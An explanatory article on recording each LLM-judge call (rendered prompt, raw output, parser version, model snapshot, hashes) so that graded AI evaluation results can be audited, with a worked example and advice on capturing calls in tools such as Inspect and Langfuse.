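# Recording what an LLM judge did, so that graded evaluation results can be audited

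## What happens when a language model grades an answer

Evaluators measure what an AI system can do by giving it a set of tasks and scoring its answers. A short program can score some answers, such as multiple-choice ones, by checking whether they match the correct option. Explanations, summaries and advice can be right in many different wordings, so evaluators often have a second language model grade them. This second model is called an LLM (large language model) judge, or sometimes an autograder. It grades using a rubric, a set of written criteria that a human grader can also use. A published score can depend on thousands of these grades, and quite possibly no person has read most of them.

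### Why a model does the grading

The simplest way to grade a free-form answer is string matching, in which a program compares the answer with a stored reference answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of models that predict events, gives the example of a model that writes "the FBI" when the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". A strict comparison marks that wrong. Looser matching can make the opposite mistake. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked two small models trivia questions and then pushed back, to see how often the models would drop a correct answer. A model that gave in might write "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", and a program that searches for "Mars" would count the answer as correct. Compared with an LLM judge, this kind of matching understated how often the models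 gave in by about 18 percentage points for one model and 24 for the other. The researchers checked their judge by reading samples, without a full set of human grades, so the gap only measures the difference between two graders, but the Mars example strongly suggests that the judge was the better one.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the use of a language model as a grader "LLM-as-a-judge" and studied it systematically. At the time, word-overlap scores worked badly on open-ended chat answers. People could grade these answers properly, but they were slow and too expensive to use at scale. The paper's strongest judge, GPT-4, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

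The practice has since spread well beyond machine learning. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to scale, flexibility, low cost and apparent agreement with people, but also cites a growing body of work that doubts whether LLM judges are valid and reliable. For some tasks, a judge is the wrong tool. *ReCoQA* (2026), a benchmark of real-estate questions with precise answers, tried an LLM judge but went back to exact matching because the judge failed correct lists whose entries were in a different order and accepted lists as answers to "how many" questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, suggests using LLM judges for items whose answers a program cannot verify. It tells evaluators to check the judge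 against human grades on a representative sample.

### One answer, step by step

In a hypothetical evaluation with invented figures, a system answers 1,000 short science questions and an LLM judge grades each answer pass or fail.

Each test item here consists of a question and a reference answer. For example, one item asks why people on Earth always see nearly the same side of the Moon, and its reference answer is that the Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to orbit the Earth once. Published benchmarks contain ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. A wrong reference answer makes the judge fail correct answers, and readers can't detect this from the pass rate alone. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a search for such faults in the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. A language model flagged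 suspect questions for human experts to review, and 98% of the questions it flagged as invalid were in fact invalid.

The next piece is the system's answer, which in the example is "The Moon does rotate, but one full turn takes about 27 days, the same as one trip round the Earth, so the same half keeps facing us." An answer can also be invalid because of a fault in the benchmark. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, describes a placeholder that one benchmark's designers had left in the instructions on answer format. It confused four of the ten models tested, and two of them returned mostly empty answers. All four gave valid answers once the placeholder was removed. Empty answers fail just as wrong ones do, so in the score this fault would have looked like ignorance of cybersecurity.

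Before the judge can grade anything, the evaluators write a prompt template, which holds the judge's instructions with blanks for the question, the reference answer and the system's answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) the template is a short Python function that takes those pieces and inserts them into fixed text. The template usually carries the rubric too. The rubric in the invented example has two lines:

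> PASS if the answer gives the same explanation as the reference answer, in any wording.
>
> FAIL if it contradicts the reference answer, omits the explanation or adds a serious factual error.

Real judge instructions can be just as short. The one in *SciEGQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about scientific documents, is a few sentences long and ends with a request for a single word.

A template can lose its rubric without anyone noticing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes how an automated process for improving a judge's instructions replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's responses no longer had the expected format, and the code that read them silently entered a score of 3 for every dimension. Human graders' scores happened to be closer to a constant 3 than to the original judge's mix of 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The process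 therefore selected the prompt with no rubric, and the mistake went unnoticed until a human audit.

Next, code fills in the blanks. The result is the rendered prompt, the exact text that goes to the judge:

```
Grade the answer below as PASS or FAIL.

PASS if the answer gives the same explanation as the reference
answer, in any wording.
FAIL if it contradicts the reference answer, omits the explanation
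or adds a serious factual error.

Question: Why do people on Earth always see nearly the same side of
the Moon?
Reference answer: The Moon turns once on its axis in the time it
takes to orbit the Earth once.
Answer to grade: The Moon does rotate, but one full turn takes about
27 days, the same as one trip round the Earth, so the same half
keeps facing us.

Explain your decision in one or two sentences. Then write a last
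line that reads GRADE: PASS or GRADE: FAIL.
```

The template in the code repository doesn't always determine the text that the judge receives. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a similar problem in multiple-choice testing, where researchers changed how prompts labelled the answer options, but made the change in one piece of prompt-building code while the scorer used another. On two benchmarks the change reached none of the scorer's prompts, although a check against the older code put the share of unchanged prompts at only 0.2% and 1.8%. Comparing hashes (short codes computed from a text, which change if the text changes) can't rule out missing content either, because a match shows only that two copies are the same, and both can lack the same paragraph. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) demonstrates a case in which required content dropped out during rendering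 while the hashes still matched.

The evaluation code now sends the rendered prompt to the judge model, which returns a response. The request and the response make up one judge call. Some calls end in a refusal. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge refused to grade a quarter of the items in a relevance task, while another, given the same prompts, refused none. Judges also tend to refuse more often on sensitive material such as medical text, so the ungraded items aren't a random sample.

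If all goes well, the response contains something like this:

```
The answer gives equal times for one rotation and one orbit, which
is the explanation in the reference answer. The figure of about
27 days is correct.
GRADE: PASS
```

This complete response is the raw output, and the explanation in it is the judge's rationale. Responses can break off before they reach the grade, especially when the evaluators allow the judge very few tokens (word fragments). In one configuration in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), judges had 16 tokens to write a single number. For every judge, fewer than 3% of outputs had no readable score, and the analysis excluded them. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that judges sometimes returned valid structured data with nothing informative in it, which is harder to spot because no error message appears.

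The parser is the code that turns the raw output into a grade. In the example it looks for the last line and reads the word after "GRADE:". Aamir and Bin Adil had a parser that searched the judge's output for the word CORRECT before it searched for INCORRECT. Since the second word contains the first, every "incorrect" became a "correct", and the first graded run had 190 correct verdicts, 10 retracted answers and not one incorrect answer. They noticed because the outcome was absurd: a very small model had scored 100% on trivia, and they had themselves read transcripts with wrong answers in them. I

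f a similar bug had misread only one verdict in ten, the score would have been plausible and the bug might well have survived.

The result is a grade, in this example a pass. If the parser can't read a grade because of an error, a refusal, a cut-off response or a wrong format, the grade is missing and the evaluators have to decide how to handle the item. *R³-Bench* (2026) gives such items zero credit but records the failure as a separate status. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) labels them "unknown", scores them as failures and reports that the other options would have given the same result on its data. If an evaluation stores only a zero, an auditor can't tell whether the answer was bad or the judge call produced no grade.

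Finally, the code averages the grades. In the invented evaluation, 640 answers pass, 330 fail, and 30 judge calls return no readable grade. The evaluators count those 30 as fails and publish a pass rate of 640 out of 1,000, or 64.0%. If they had dropped the 30 items, the pass rate would have been 640 out of 970, or 66.0%, and neither figure would have seemed odd to a reader.

### What an audit has to find out

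An audit of a graded result has to determine whether the grading followed its published description, whether repeating it would produce the same grades, and whether those grades were right.

A reader cannot answer any of these questions from the 64.0% figure. On the first, the evaluators may have described their rubric accurately but sent the judge 1,000 prompts without it, and they would still have got a percentage. The reader also cannot tell from the figure that 30 of the fails are missing grades.

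The second question arises because language models don't always give the same response to the same prompt. The International Network points out that outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, for provider-side reasons such as how requests are batched. The average from one run doesn't show how many grades would change in another. Even if a second run also averaged 64.0%, different answers could have passed and failed.

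When an LLM judge's grades are averaged, errors in opposite directions cancel. In *ReCoQA*, for four systems, the judge's average was within about 0.3 percentage points of the exact-match average, although the researchers had found the judge both failing correct answers and passing wrong ones. The averages alone can't show whether the judge made few mistakes or many that offset each other.

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. The parser that read "incorrect" as "correct" would have done so on every run, so its results would have been repeatable but wrong. A judge can also follow its published instructions exactly and still fail a good answer because the reference answer is wrong.

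Such faults have changed real scores substantially. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks for AI agents, led to a 16% underestimate for the model Sonnet 4.5. It also reports that overly strict grading in another benchmark, CORE-Bench, led to a 17% underestimate for Opus 4.5. Researchers found both faults by going through logs.

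The task log records the evaluated system doing the task, before any grading. In the example, it holds the question about the Moon and the system's answer. The judge log records the grading. It contains one judge record for each judge call, which holds the grade the evaluators took from that call and whatever else they stored about it, such as the rendered prompt and the raw output. The International Network tells evaluators to keep both logs because it considers summary statistics "insufficient on their own", and Kirgis and colleagues want the grader's input, rubric and decision logged next to the submission. An outsider who has only the task log can regrade the 1,000 answers, and may well get a different pass rate, but cannot find out how the evaluators got the published 64.0%.

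## What to record for each grade

Each record in the judge log has to hold enough information to explain one grade. Here is a complete record for the Moon question in the invented evaluation, written in JSON, a common plain-text format for structured data. The model name, provider, dates, identifiers and hashes are also invented. A real file would leave out the notes after the double slashes, because standard JSON doesn't allow comments. The long texts appear as lists of lines only to fit the page.

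```
{
  // Which grade this is
  "run_id": "science-qa-run-07",
  "run_purpose": "final",            // or "debugging", "tuning"
  "item_id": "sci-0412",             // same identifier as in the task log
  "call_id": "run-07-sci-0412-1",

  // What the evaluators put into the prompt
  "dataset_version": "1.3",          // fixes question and reference answer
  "rubric_version": "2.0",
  "template_version": "2.1",
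  "answer_to_grade": [
    "The Moon does rotate, but one full turn takes about",
    "27 days, the same as one trip round the Earth, so the same half",
    "keeps facing us."
  ],
  "answer_truncated": false,         // true if code shortened the answer

  // The exact text that went to the judge
  "rendered_prompt": [
    "Grade the answer below as PASS or FAIL.",
    "",
    "PASS if the answer gives the same explanation as the reference",
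    "answer, in any wording.",
    "FAIL if it contradicts the reference answer, omits the explanation",
    "or adds a serious factual error.",
    "",
    "Question: Why do people on Earth always see nearly the same side of",
    "the Moon?",
    "Reference answer: The Moon turns once on its axis in the time it",
    "takes to orbit the Earth once.",
    "Answer to grade: The Moon does rotate, but one full turn takes about",
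    "27 days, the same as one trip round the Earth, so the same half",
    "keeps facing us.",
    "",
    "Explain your decision in one or two sentences. Then write a last",
    "line that reads GRADE: PASS or GRADE: FAIL."
  ],

  // Who graded, and with which settings
  "model_requested": "examplejudge",             // may change its meaning
  "model_returned": "examplejudge-2026-08-03",   // the dated snapshot
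  "provider": "Example Cloud",
  "called_at": "2026-09-14T10:32:07Z",
  "temperature": 0,
  "reasoning_effort": "low",
  "max_output_tokens": 400,

  // What came back, and what the code made of it
  "raw_output": [
    "The answer gives equal times for one rotation and one orbit, which",
    "is the explanation in the reference answer. The figure of about",
    "27 days is correct.",
    "GRADE: PASS"
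  ],
  "parser_version": "1.4",
  "status": "graded",                // or "missing", with the cause
  "grade": "pass",
  "code_commit": "a41f9c2",          // exact state of the evaluation code

  // Hashes, shortened to eight characters
  "hashes": {
    "rubric": "5e0c71d2",
    "template": "91ab3f60",
    "answer": "d2487bc9",
    "rendered_prompt": "7f19e4a5"
  }
}
```

A working log would also have fields for timings, retries and error messages.

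### What an audit loses without each field

The item identifier connects the grade to the question, to the system's answer in the task log and to any human label for that answer. Without it, an auditor with two runs can compare only their averages. If one judge call grades several criteria, the response also needs an identifier for each criterion. Otherwise, if the judge returned a list of verdicts but skipped the third criterion, every later verdict would be matched to the wrong criterion. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), a test of how well judges check the work of AI agents, uses a batch output format that ties each judgment to a named criterion.

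An auditor needs the run identifier and purpose to know which run produced a grade and why the evaluators did that run. Evaluators normally run the judge several times while they fix bugs and adjust the rubric. Suppose the invented log held four full runs, with pass rates between 61% and 66%. Without a recorded purpose for each run, an auditor couldn't tell whether the evaluators had planned the 64.0% run as the final one or had picked it afterwards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to tag their logs with this information and to tune on different items from those used for the reported result. An auditor can use the purpose and item identifiers to check whether the evaluators had already used any of the 1,000 questions for tuning.

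The judge may receive a different answer from the one in the task log. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source evaluation software that can cut long texts to a set length and strip a model's visible reasoning from its answer before the judge sees it. Both options are sensible, but if the cut removes a required explanation, the judge would be right to fail the text it read even though the full answer should have passed. An auditor who sees only the full answer would think the judge had made a mistake.

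The rubric version and template version help an auditor check whether the grading followed its published description. *JudgeSense* withdrew an earlier version of its benchmark partly because one template reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated the measured disagreement for every judge. When someone finds a fault like that, the template version in each record shows which grades it affected.

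Many providers offer model names that point to different versions over time. A dated snapshot fixes the version. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) discloses that its judges had undated identifiers, so a reader who repeats the study later and gets different verdicts can't rule out that the judge changed. If a provider offers no snapshot, the date of the call is the next best record, and the study of agent rubrics lists access dates for its closed models. Even with a precise name, a repeat may be impossible because providers retire models. The old records are then the only evidence of how the judge graded. Lushtaku and colleagues point out that this is happening to GPT-4o, which served as the judge in several widely used benchmarks.

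The provider matters as well as the model. According to the International Network, different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because some allow only shorter inputs or store the weights at lower precision. How the model is called can also matter. In *JudgeSense*, one judge agreed with itself much less often when called through an agent harness, the software that runs a model as an agent, than when called directly.

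The record should include the judge's sampling and reasoning settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort, which sets how much the model works through before it answers. Evaluators can't always choose these settings. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, one judge ran at temperature 1.0 because its provider enforced that value, while the others ran at 0. A wrong setting also may not show in the results. *JudgeSense* discarded a pilot in which a misconfigured setting, which nothing in the output revealed, made judges disagree with themselves so often that it hid the whole effect under study. The record should therefore give actual values where the evaluator can find them, rather than "default", because defaults may change.

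Recording the raw output and the parser version helps an auditor find errors made in converting the judge's response to a grade. If Aamir and Bin Adil had kept only the grades from the parser that turned every "incorrect" into "correct", the judge would have appeared to mark nearly everything correct. The raw output shows what the judge wrote, and the parser version shows which other grades came from the same faulty code. The raw output also contains the judge's rationale, although how far an auditor should trust it is a separate question.

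The status field distinguishes the 30 missing grades in the invented evaluation from the 330 real fails. Finally, the code commit identifies the exact version of the program that built the prompts, parsed the responses and averaged the grades. An auditor who finds a discrepancy can look for the cause in that version. Other software can matter too, so Lushtaku and colleagues also store the command that started the run and the versions of the main packages it used.

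### Why a template and its inputs are not enough

The rendered prompt is worth recording for each grade, even though the template is the same for all 1,000 calls and the answers are already in the task log. Combining the two reproduces the prompt only if nothing else changed the text before it reached the judge.

Truncation is the most obvious problem. Suppose the invented evaluation's code had cut every answer at 500 characters, and one system answer described the Moon at length before explaining its rotation at the end. The judge would not receive the explanation and would fail the answer for omitting it. An auditor who filled in the template with the full answer would see a prompt containing a good explanation, followed by a fail, and would wrongly count the fail as a judge error.

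Formatting can also change, for example when code escapes quotation marks, drops line breaks or converts a table to plain text. A model server usually wraps each message in its own markers, and the International Network lists mistakes in that wrapping among the reasons a model may perform worse than it should. If an outside provider does the wrapping, evaluators can record only the text their own code sent.

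The third problem is order. A judge comparing two answers may favour one because of its position, so evaluators often shuffle them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* logs the seed, the number that determines the shuffle. A reader can reproduce the order from the seed, but only with code that draws random numbers the same way as the original. The rendered prompt shows which answer came first even if the reader doesn't have that code.

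Kirgis and colleagues describe the same difficulty for the agents under evaluation. An agent's exact input can be hard to reconstruct because the benchmark, the agent software and the model provider each supply part of it. A judge's input is usually simpler, but code assembles it from parts too.

### How much wording and order matter

Small differences between the template and the rendered prompt can matter, because a judge's grade can depend on how the request is phrased and arranged. *JudgeSense* tested the effect of wording with 25 judges on 880 items. One of its pairs of instructions reads "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO". Each judge graded each item twice under each wording, so the researchers could subtract its disagreement with itself under the same wording from its disagreement across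 wordings. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, although the effect reached their threshold for practical importance on only two. The effect was largest for ratings from 1 to 5, at roughly three times that of the next most affected task.

Two smaller tests gave different results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges compared pairs of responses to ten questions under two prompts, with 20 trials for each. Switching prompts changed which response the judge preferred in most trials for 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. The sample was small, and one prompt also contained step-by-step instructions, so the prompts may have differed in more than style. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) changed the output format and told the judge to write its reasons before its verdict, and the judge still gave the same verdict on 275 of 299 conversations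 (92.0%). Other judge models agreed with it in only 77% to 90% of cases, so on that task the choice of judge mattered more than the prompt. Still, at the same 8% rate of change, about 80 of the 1,000 grades in the invented evaluation would be different.

Order within a single prompt also affects grades. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores shifted when researchers changed the score labels, the reference answer or the order of the rubric's levels. When one prompt asks for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria also biases the scores, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that correcting for the position of the score options doesn't remove this bias.

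The other criteria in a prompt can affect the verdict on a criterion as much as its position does. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) states that a judge should ideally give the same verdict on a criterion whichever other criteria are in the prompt. Asking about all the criteria at once is cheaper, but each verdict may then depend on the rest of the list. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* asks about one criterion at a time in its main runs, partly to avoid halo effects, in which one strong impression influences all the other ratings.

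*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) contains a clear case of one question affecting the answer to another. The study covers explanations that language models write for people whose requests a rule system has denied. In one example, a family applying for public housing has too many assets and also owns a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualifies it. An explanation that mentions only the assets is true, but a family that acts on it will be denied again when it reapplies. As advice, an explanation is good if changing the facts it names could get the request approved, and Arunkumar can compute that from the rules.

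Responding to a single prompt, judges rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether its reasons were true, whether changing exactly the facts it named would get the request approved, and how good it was overall. Arunkumar then used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well each rating separated good explanations from bad ones.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good explanation has a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, with a tie counting as half. A judge that rates at random scores 0.5, and a judge that rates every good explanation above every bad one scores 1. For example, if two good explanations get 5 and 4 and two bad ones get 4 and 2, the good explanation has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs and ties in the other, so the AUROC is 3.5 divided by 4, or 0.875. Only the order of the ratings counts, so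 a judge could become much stricter and pass far fewer answers while keeping the same AUROC.

One judge, GPT-6 Luna, rated the overall quality of 700 explanations. Its ratings had an AUROC of 0.94 when the quality question followed the other two questions in the same prompt, and 0.89 (95% interval 0.86 to 0.91) when Arunkumar asked it alone in a separate call. Counting ties as half, the judge put about 6 pairs in 100 in the wrong order with the joint prompt and about 11 with the separate call. The AUROC for its rating of whether a change would work was almost the same either way, at 0.96 in the joint prompt and 0.97 alone.

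Arunkumar concludes that part of the quality rating's strength came from the question before it. That seems right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the separate call also removed the question about true reasons. That question is the less likely source of the help, since it separated good explanations from bad ones poorly. The result covers one judge on one kind of task, but the lesson for logging is fairly general. The two set-ups measured different things, and a record that includes the wording of the quality question but omits the two questions before it wouldn't show which set-up was used.

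### How hashes show what changed

When two runs give different results, someone has to find out what differed. Comparing 1,000 prompts by eye is hopeless, and version numbers help only if people remember to change them. With stored hashes, a program can compare the two runs in seconds. Suppose the evaluators repeat the invented evaluation a week later, on the same stored answers, and the pass rate drops to 61.0%. For the Moon question the two records contain these hashes:

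| Part | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 5e0c71d2 | 5e0c71d2 |
| Template | 91ab3f60 | c37d08be |
| Answer | d2487bc9 | d2487bc9 |
| Rendered prompt | 7f19e4a5 | b86612fd |

The rubric and the answer are unchanged, so the difference must be in the text around them. A single hash of the whole prompt would have shown only that something had changed. The number of prompts that changed also helps locate the cause. A new template changes the rendered prompt for all 1,000 items. If only 12 rendered prompts differ while the template, rubric and answers match, the cause is probably in the code that handles unusual answers, such as very long ones. Lushtaku and colleagues record separate hashes for each run, covering the judge's system prompt, the user prompt template and the selection of test instructions.

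An extra space and a missing rubric both produce a completely different hash, so the evaluators still need the stored text to see what changed and by how much. A changed template also wouldn't prove that the change caused the fall to 61.0%, because the judge might have graded some answers differently anyway. To find out, the evaluators could run the old and new templates several times each on the same answers. Hashes can also help show that nobody altered a log after the run, but only with further precautions.

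### What published guidance asks for

The International Network comes closest to asking for the whole judge record. It explicitly asks for task logs and judge logs, along with the model version, provider, code commit and protocol settings, including inference settings, prompt templates and scoring configurations. It warns that logs without these details may be impossible to interpret later. However, "model version" could mean the evaluated model alone, so an evaluator could follow the guidance without recording which version of the judge did the grading.

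Kirgis and colleagues ask for less: the grader's input, rubric and decision. They want these in the log because grading itself can distort a score. Judges vary between runs, matching rules can be too rigid, and reference answers change. With these records, an auditor could find a missing rubric or an outdated reference answer, but might miss a parser fault, since a team could store the parsed grade as the "decision" and discard the judge's raw output. Keeping the raw output lets the auditor detect that fault too.

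*LLJ Cards*, by Chehbouni and colleagues, has a different purpose. It consists of 45 questions on five cards, which cover the context of the evaluation, its criteria, the judge's set-up, the evidence that the judge works, and the trials that came before the final version. Several questions overlap with the judge record. They cover the judge model's version, the date of access, its settings, the structure of the prompt and how the final score is produced. Chehbouni and colleagues complain that some papers name only "ChatGPT", with no version. The cards also cover which other models and prompts the evaluators tried, and what happened.

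Many of the other questions on the cards cannot be answered from a log. These include who the evaluation is for, where the criteria came from, whose values they reflect, what they miss and whether anyone should evaluate the concept at all. In the invented evaluation, the log shows that the judge failed answers that omitted the explanation, but only the design documentation can explain why the evaluators chose to fail a correct answer for that omission.

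Design documentation can't replace call records either. The cards call for examples of the final prompts, and a completed set could describe the invented evaluation accurately even if a bug had removed the rubric from all 1,000 prompts. An auditor needs both the documentation and the record of each call to check what the evaluators did for each answer against what they meant to do.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) publishes only part of this record. For each candidate program it evaluated, it provides a record that includes the text of the judge's verdict. It also provides its test suites and a script that reproduces all 1,642 candidate scores, which is possible because the scores come from running tests. It withholds the judge configurations and every prompt sent to a model, on the grounds that a reader can reconstruct the judge set-ups from their public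 sources. A reader can therefore read the judge's verdicts and build a plausible prompt, but can't confirm that the judge received that prompt.

### A minimal and a full record

The International Network recognises that evaluators with limited resources may have to set priorities, and calls it an open question which items should come first. For judge records, a reasonable rule is to save first what nobody can recreate later.

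| Part of the record | Minimal set | The full set adds |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Item and run identifiers, purpose of the run | Call identifier, dataset version |
| Judge's input | Rendered prompt | Answer as a separate field, rubric and template versions, truncation marker, seed for any shuffle |
| Judge | Model snapshot, provider, date, sampling and reasoning settings | Model name as requested, package versions |
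| Result | Raw output, status, grade | Parser version |
| Code and comparison | Code commit | Hash of each part |

The minimal set leaves out items that an auditor can usually recover from the rest. Anyone can compute a hash from stored text, and the commit identifies the parser if the parser is in the same repository. The rendered prompt already contains the answer and the rubric, though extracting them may take a small script. This set is enough for debugging runs and for internal results that nobody will compare with later ones, and it's a good starting point for a team that would otherwise store only the grades.

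The full set is better when other people will rely on the result or the evaluators will reproduce it every few months. It's worth the extra work whenever the code shortens answers, shuffles options or puts several questions in one prompt, because that's when people misread a bare prompt or miss a change. Storage is rarely a good reason to record less. A record like the one for the Moon question takes up about three kilobytes, so all 1,000 would fit into about three megabytes. Logs become much larger when the judge reads long agent transcripts, but the evaluators can store each transcript once, under its hash, and refer to it in the judge records. They can also store fields that stay the same throughout a run, such as the code commit, in one file for the whole run. The model name that the provider returns belongs in every record, since an undated name can start to point to a new version partway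 through the run.

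## How to capture judge calls in the pipeline

Several parts of a judge record exist only briefly while the evaluation runs. The code usually discards each prompt after sending it, and the exact name of the model that answered arrives with the response. Evaluators therefore need a recorder, which is code that saves this information during the run.

### Where to put the recorder

The best place to record a judge call is the last point in the evaluators' code before it sends the request to the judge model. By then the code has filled in the template, shortened long answers and shuffled any options. The recorder should save the same text that the code sends. A copy built separately for the log could differ from what the judge received, much as the two pieces of prompt-building code differed in *Auditing the Audit*.

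*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, distinguishes two ways to capture model calls. Integrated instrumentation is code inside the program, such as a wrapper around the function that calls the model. Boundary interception collects the traffic outside the program, such as at a gateway server that all model requests pass through. Most of the logging methods in the survey use integrated instrumentation, and few combine the two.

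A wrapper is a better main recorder of judge calls than a gateway because it has access to the item identifier. A gateway would record the 1,000 prompts in the hypothetical evaluation but couldn't match them to items unless the code had attached identifiers. A gateway is still useful as a check because it also captures calls from code that nobody remembered to wrap. If the wrapper logged 1,000 calls and the gateway counted 1,040, the evaluators would need to explain the other 40, some of which might be automatic retries.

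Neither method helps much when another product makes the judge call. Langfuse, a product for monitoring applications built on language models, can run LLM judges itself. According to Langfuse's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a worker process outside the user's application renders the prompt and calls the judge. A wrapper in the evaluators' program would miss those calls, so the evaluators would have to rely on the trace that Langfuse stores.

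### Writing the request before sending it

The wrapper below saves the request first and the response afterwards. It's pseudocode, so the names are only illustrative.

```
function call_judge(item_id, judge, prompt, settings):
    call_id = new_unique_id()

    write_log("request", call_id, RUN_ID, item_id,
              judge, prompt, settings, now())
    force_log_to_disk()

    try:
        response = send(judge, prompt, settings)
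    catch error:
        write_log("error", call_id, error, now())
        return call_id, NOTHING

    write_log("response", call_id, response.text,
              response.model, now())
    return call_id, response

function grade_item(item, answer):
    prompt = fill_template(item, answer)
    call_id, response = call_judge(item.id, JUDGE, prompt, SETTINGS)
    grade, status = parse(response)     # NOTHING gives "missing"
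    write_log("grade", item.id, call_id, grade, status,
              PARSER_VERSION)
    return grade
```

The request, the response and the grade are separate entries that share a call identifier, so a short script can join them into one judge record later. A command forces the log to disk because operating systems keep newly written data in memory for a while, and a power failure would erase it. The wrapper shouldn't save the access key that accompanies each request, since other people will read the log.

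If the program crashed with ten judge calls in progress, the wrapper above would leave ten requests without responses in the log. A simpler wrapper that wrote everything when the response arrived would leave no record of those calls. The evaluators couldn't tell from the unanswered requests whether the judge had received them, but they would know which items to grade again. An auditor who later finds two calls for one item may suspect that someone repeated the grading until the answer passed, but an unanswered first request is good evidence that the item was graded again because the first call was interrupted.

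### Linking the call to the answer and the grade

Tracing software organises records of this kind into traces and spans. A trace is the record of one whole operation, and a span is one timed step inside it. Each span has its own identifier and, unless it's the outermost one, the identifier of the span that contains it. Software can use these to rebuild the order and nesting of the steps. For the Moon question, the trace could look like this:

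```
item sci-0412
├── answer            the evaluated system answers the question
└── grade
    ├── render        code turns the template into the prompt
    ├── judge call    run-07-sci-0412-1
    └── parse         code turns the raw output into "pass"
```

The judge call gets its own span, separate from the grading step around it. If an item fails because the parser crashed, the trace shows a completed judge call followed by a failed parsing step.

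This structure is possible when one program both answers and grades. Evaluators often grade later with different software, which puts the judge call in a different trace from the answer. Each judge record then needs the identifier of the answer's trace in the task log, and each grade needs the identifier of the judge call that produced it. With these identifiers, an auditor can follow a surprising grade back to the judge's prompt or find every judge call that graded a given answer.

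All these links depend on item identifiers that stay the same between runs. Inspect, the open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can number items automatically. Its documentation page *Log Files* warns that these numbers don't work for matching items between an interrupted run and its retry if the dataset is shuffled. Inspect detects shuffling done with its own method, but not shuffling done in other ways. Explicit identifiers in the dataset avoid the problem.

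### Parallel calls, cached responses and several judges

Evaluators usually run several judge calls at once, so a short answer may come back before a long one sent earlier. Code that pairs responses with items by order of arrival would then give items each other's grades, and the error wouldn't show in the pass rate, which would stay the same. Matching responses to items by call identifier prevents this. The workers also need a safe way to share the log, such as a single queue that writes one entry at a time, because simultaneous writes can garble each other.

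Running more calls at once can also mean losing more data in a crash. Inspect writes completed samples (its word for items) to the log file during the run, but UK AISI notes that it writes them less often when more samples run concurrently. By default, Inspect allows 10 connections to a model and 11 samples in progress. With 100 connections for 100 samples, an interruption may leave very few completed samples to recover. A retry creates a new log file, so evaluators should keep the interrupted one as well.

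Caching can make a judge look more consistent than it is. Evaluation software may store responses and reuse them when a request is repeated, which saves money while evaluators fix other parts of the code. If the evaluators reran the invented evaluation with caching on, they would get 64.0% again, with every grade unchanged, because the judge would not have graded anything new. The record of a reused response should include a cache marker and the original call's identifier and date.

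Model providers also have caches, but these usually store the processing of a prompt's repeated opening, such as a rubric shared by 1,000 calls, and the model still writes a new response each time. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard field names for model calls, has fields for the number of input tokens read from a provider's cache. A high number there is not evidence that the judge reused an earlier grade.

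When several judges grade each item, each call needs its own record. The final grade also needs a record, which lists the calls and the rule that combined them. If two judges pass the Moon answer and a third fails it, but the log keeps only the majority verdict, an auditor can't see that the judges disagreed or find out later whether one of them had been failing nearly everything.

### Keeping evaluators away from their own traces

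Monitoring products can automatically apply a judge to every model call that matches a rule. If the rule covers all model calls in a project and the judge's traces go into the same project, the judge will also grade its own responses, then its grades of those responses, and so on. Each of the 1,000 answers could start a chain of calls that keeps adding charges until someone notices. Even one extra round would mix grades of the judge's writing with grades of the system's answers.

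The remedy is to label judge traces and exclude them from the rule. Excluding only the outer grading step may not be enough, because the model call nested inside it can still match a rule that selects all model calls. Langfuse puts judge traces in the `langfuse-llm-as-a-judge` environment, which users can filter by. When an evaluation fails, Langfuse tells users to rerun the judge on the original application data rather than on the judge's traces.

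### What Inspect records

Inspect stores each call to a language model as a model event. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* lists the event's fields, including the model's name and role, the input messages, the settings, the output, the number of retries, any error and the completion time. A cache field shows whether the call read from Inspect's cache or wrote to it. Other events mark the start and end of spans, and Inspect can use them to rebuild the event tree.

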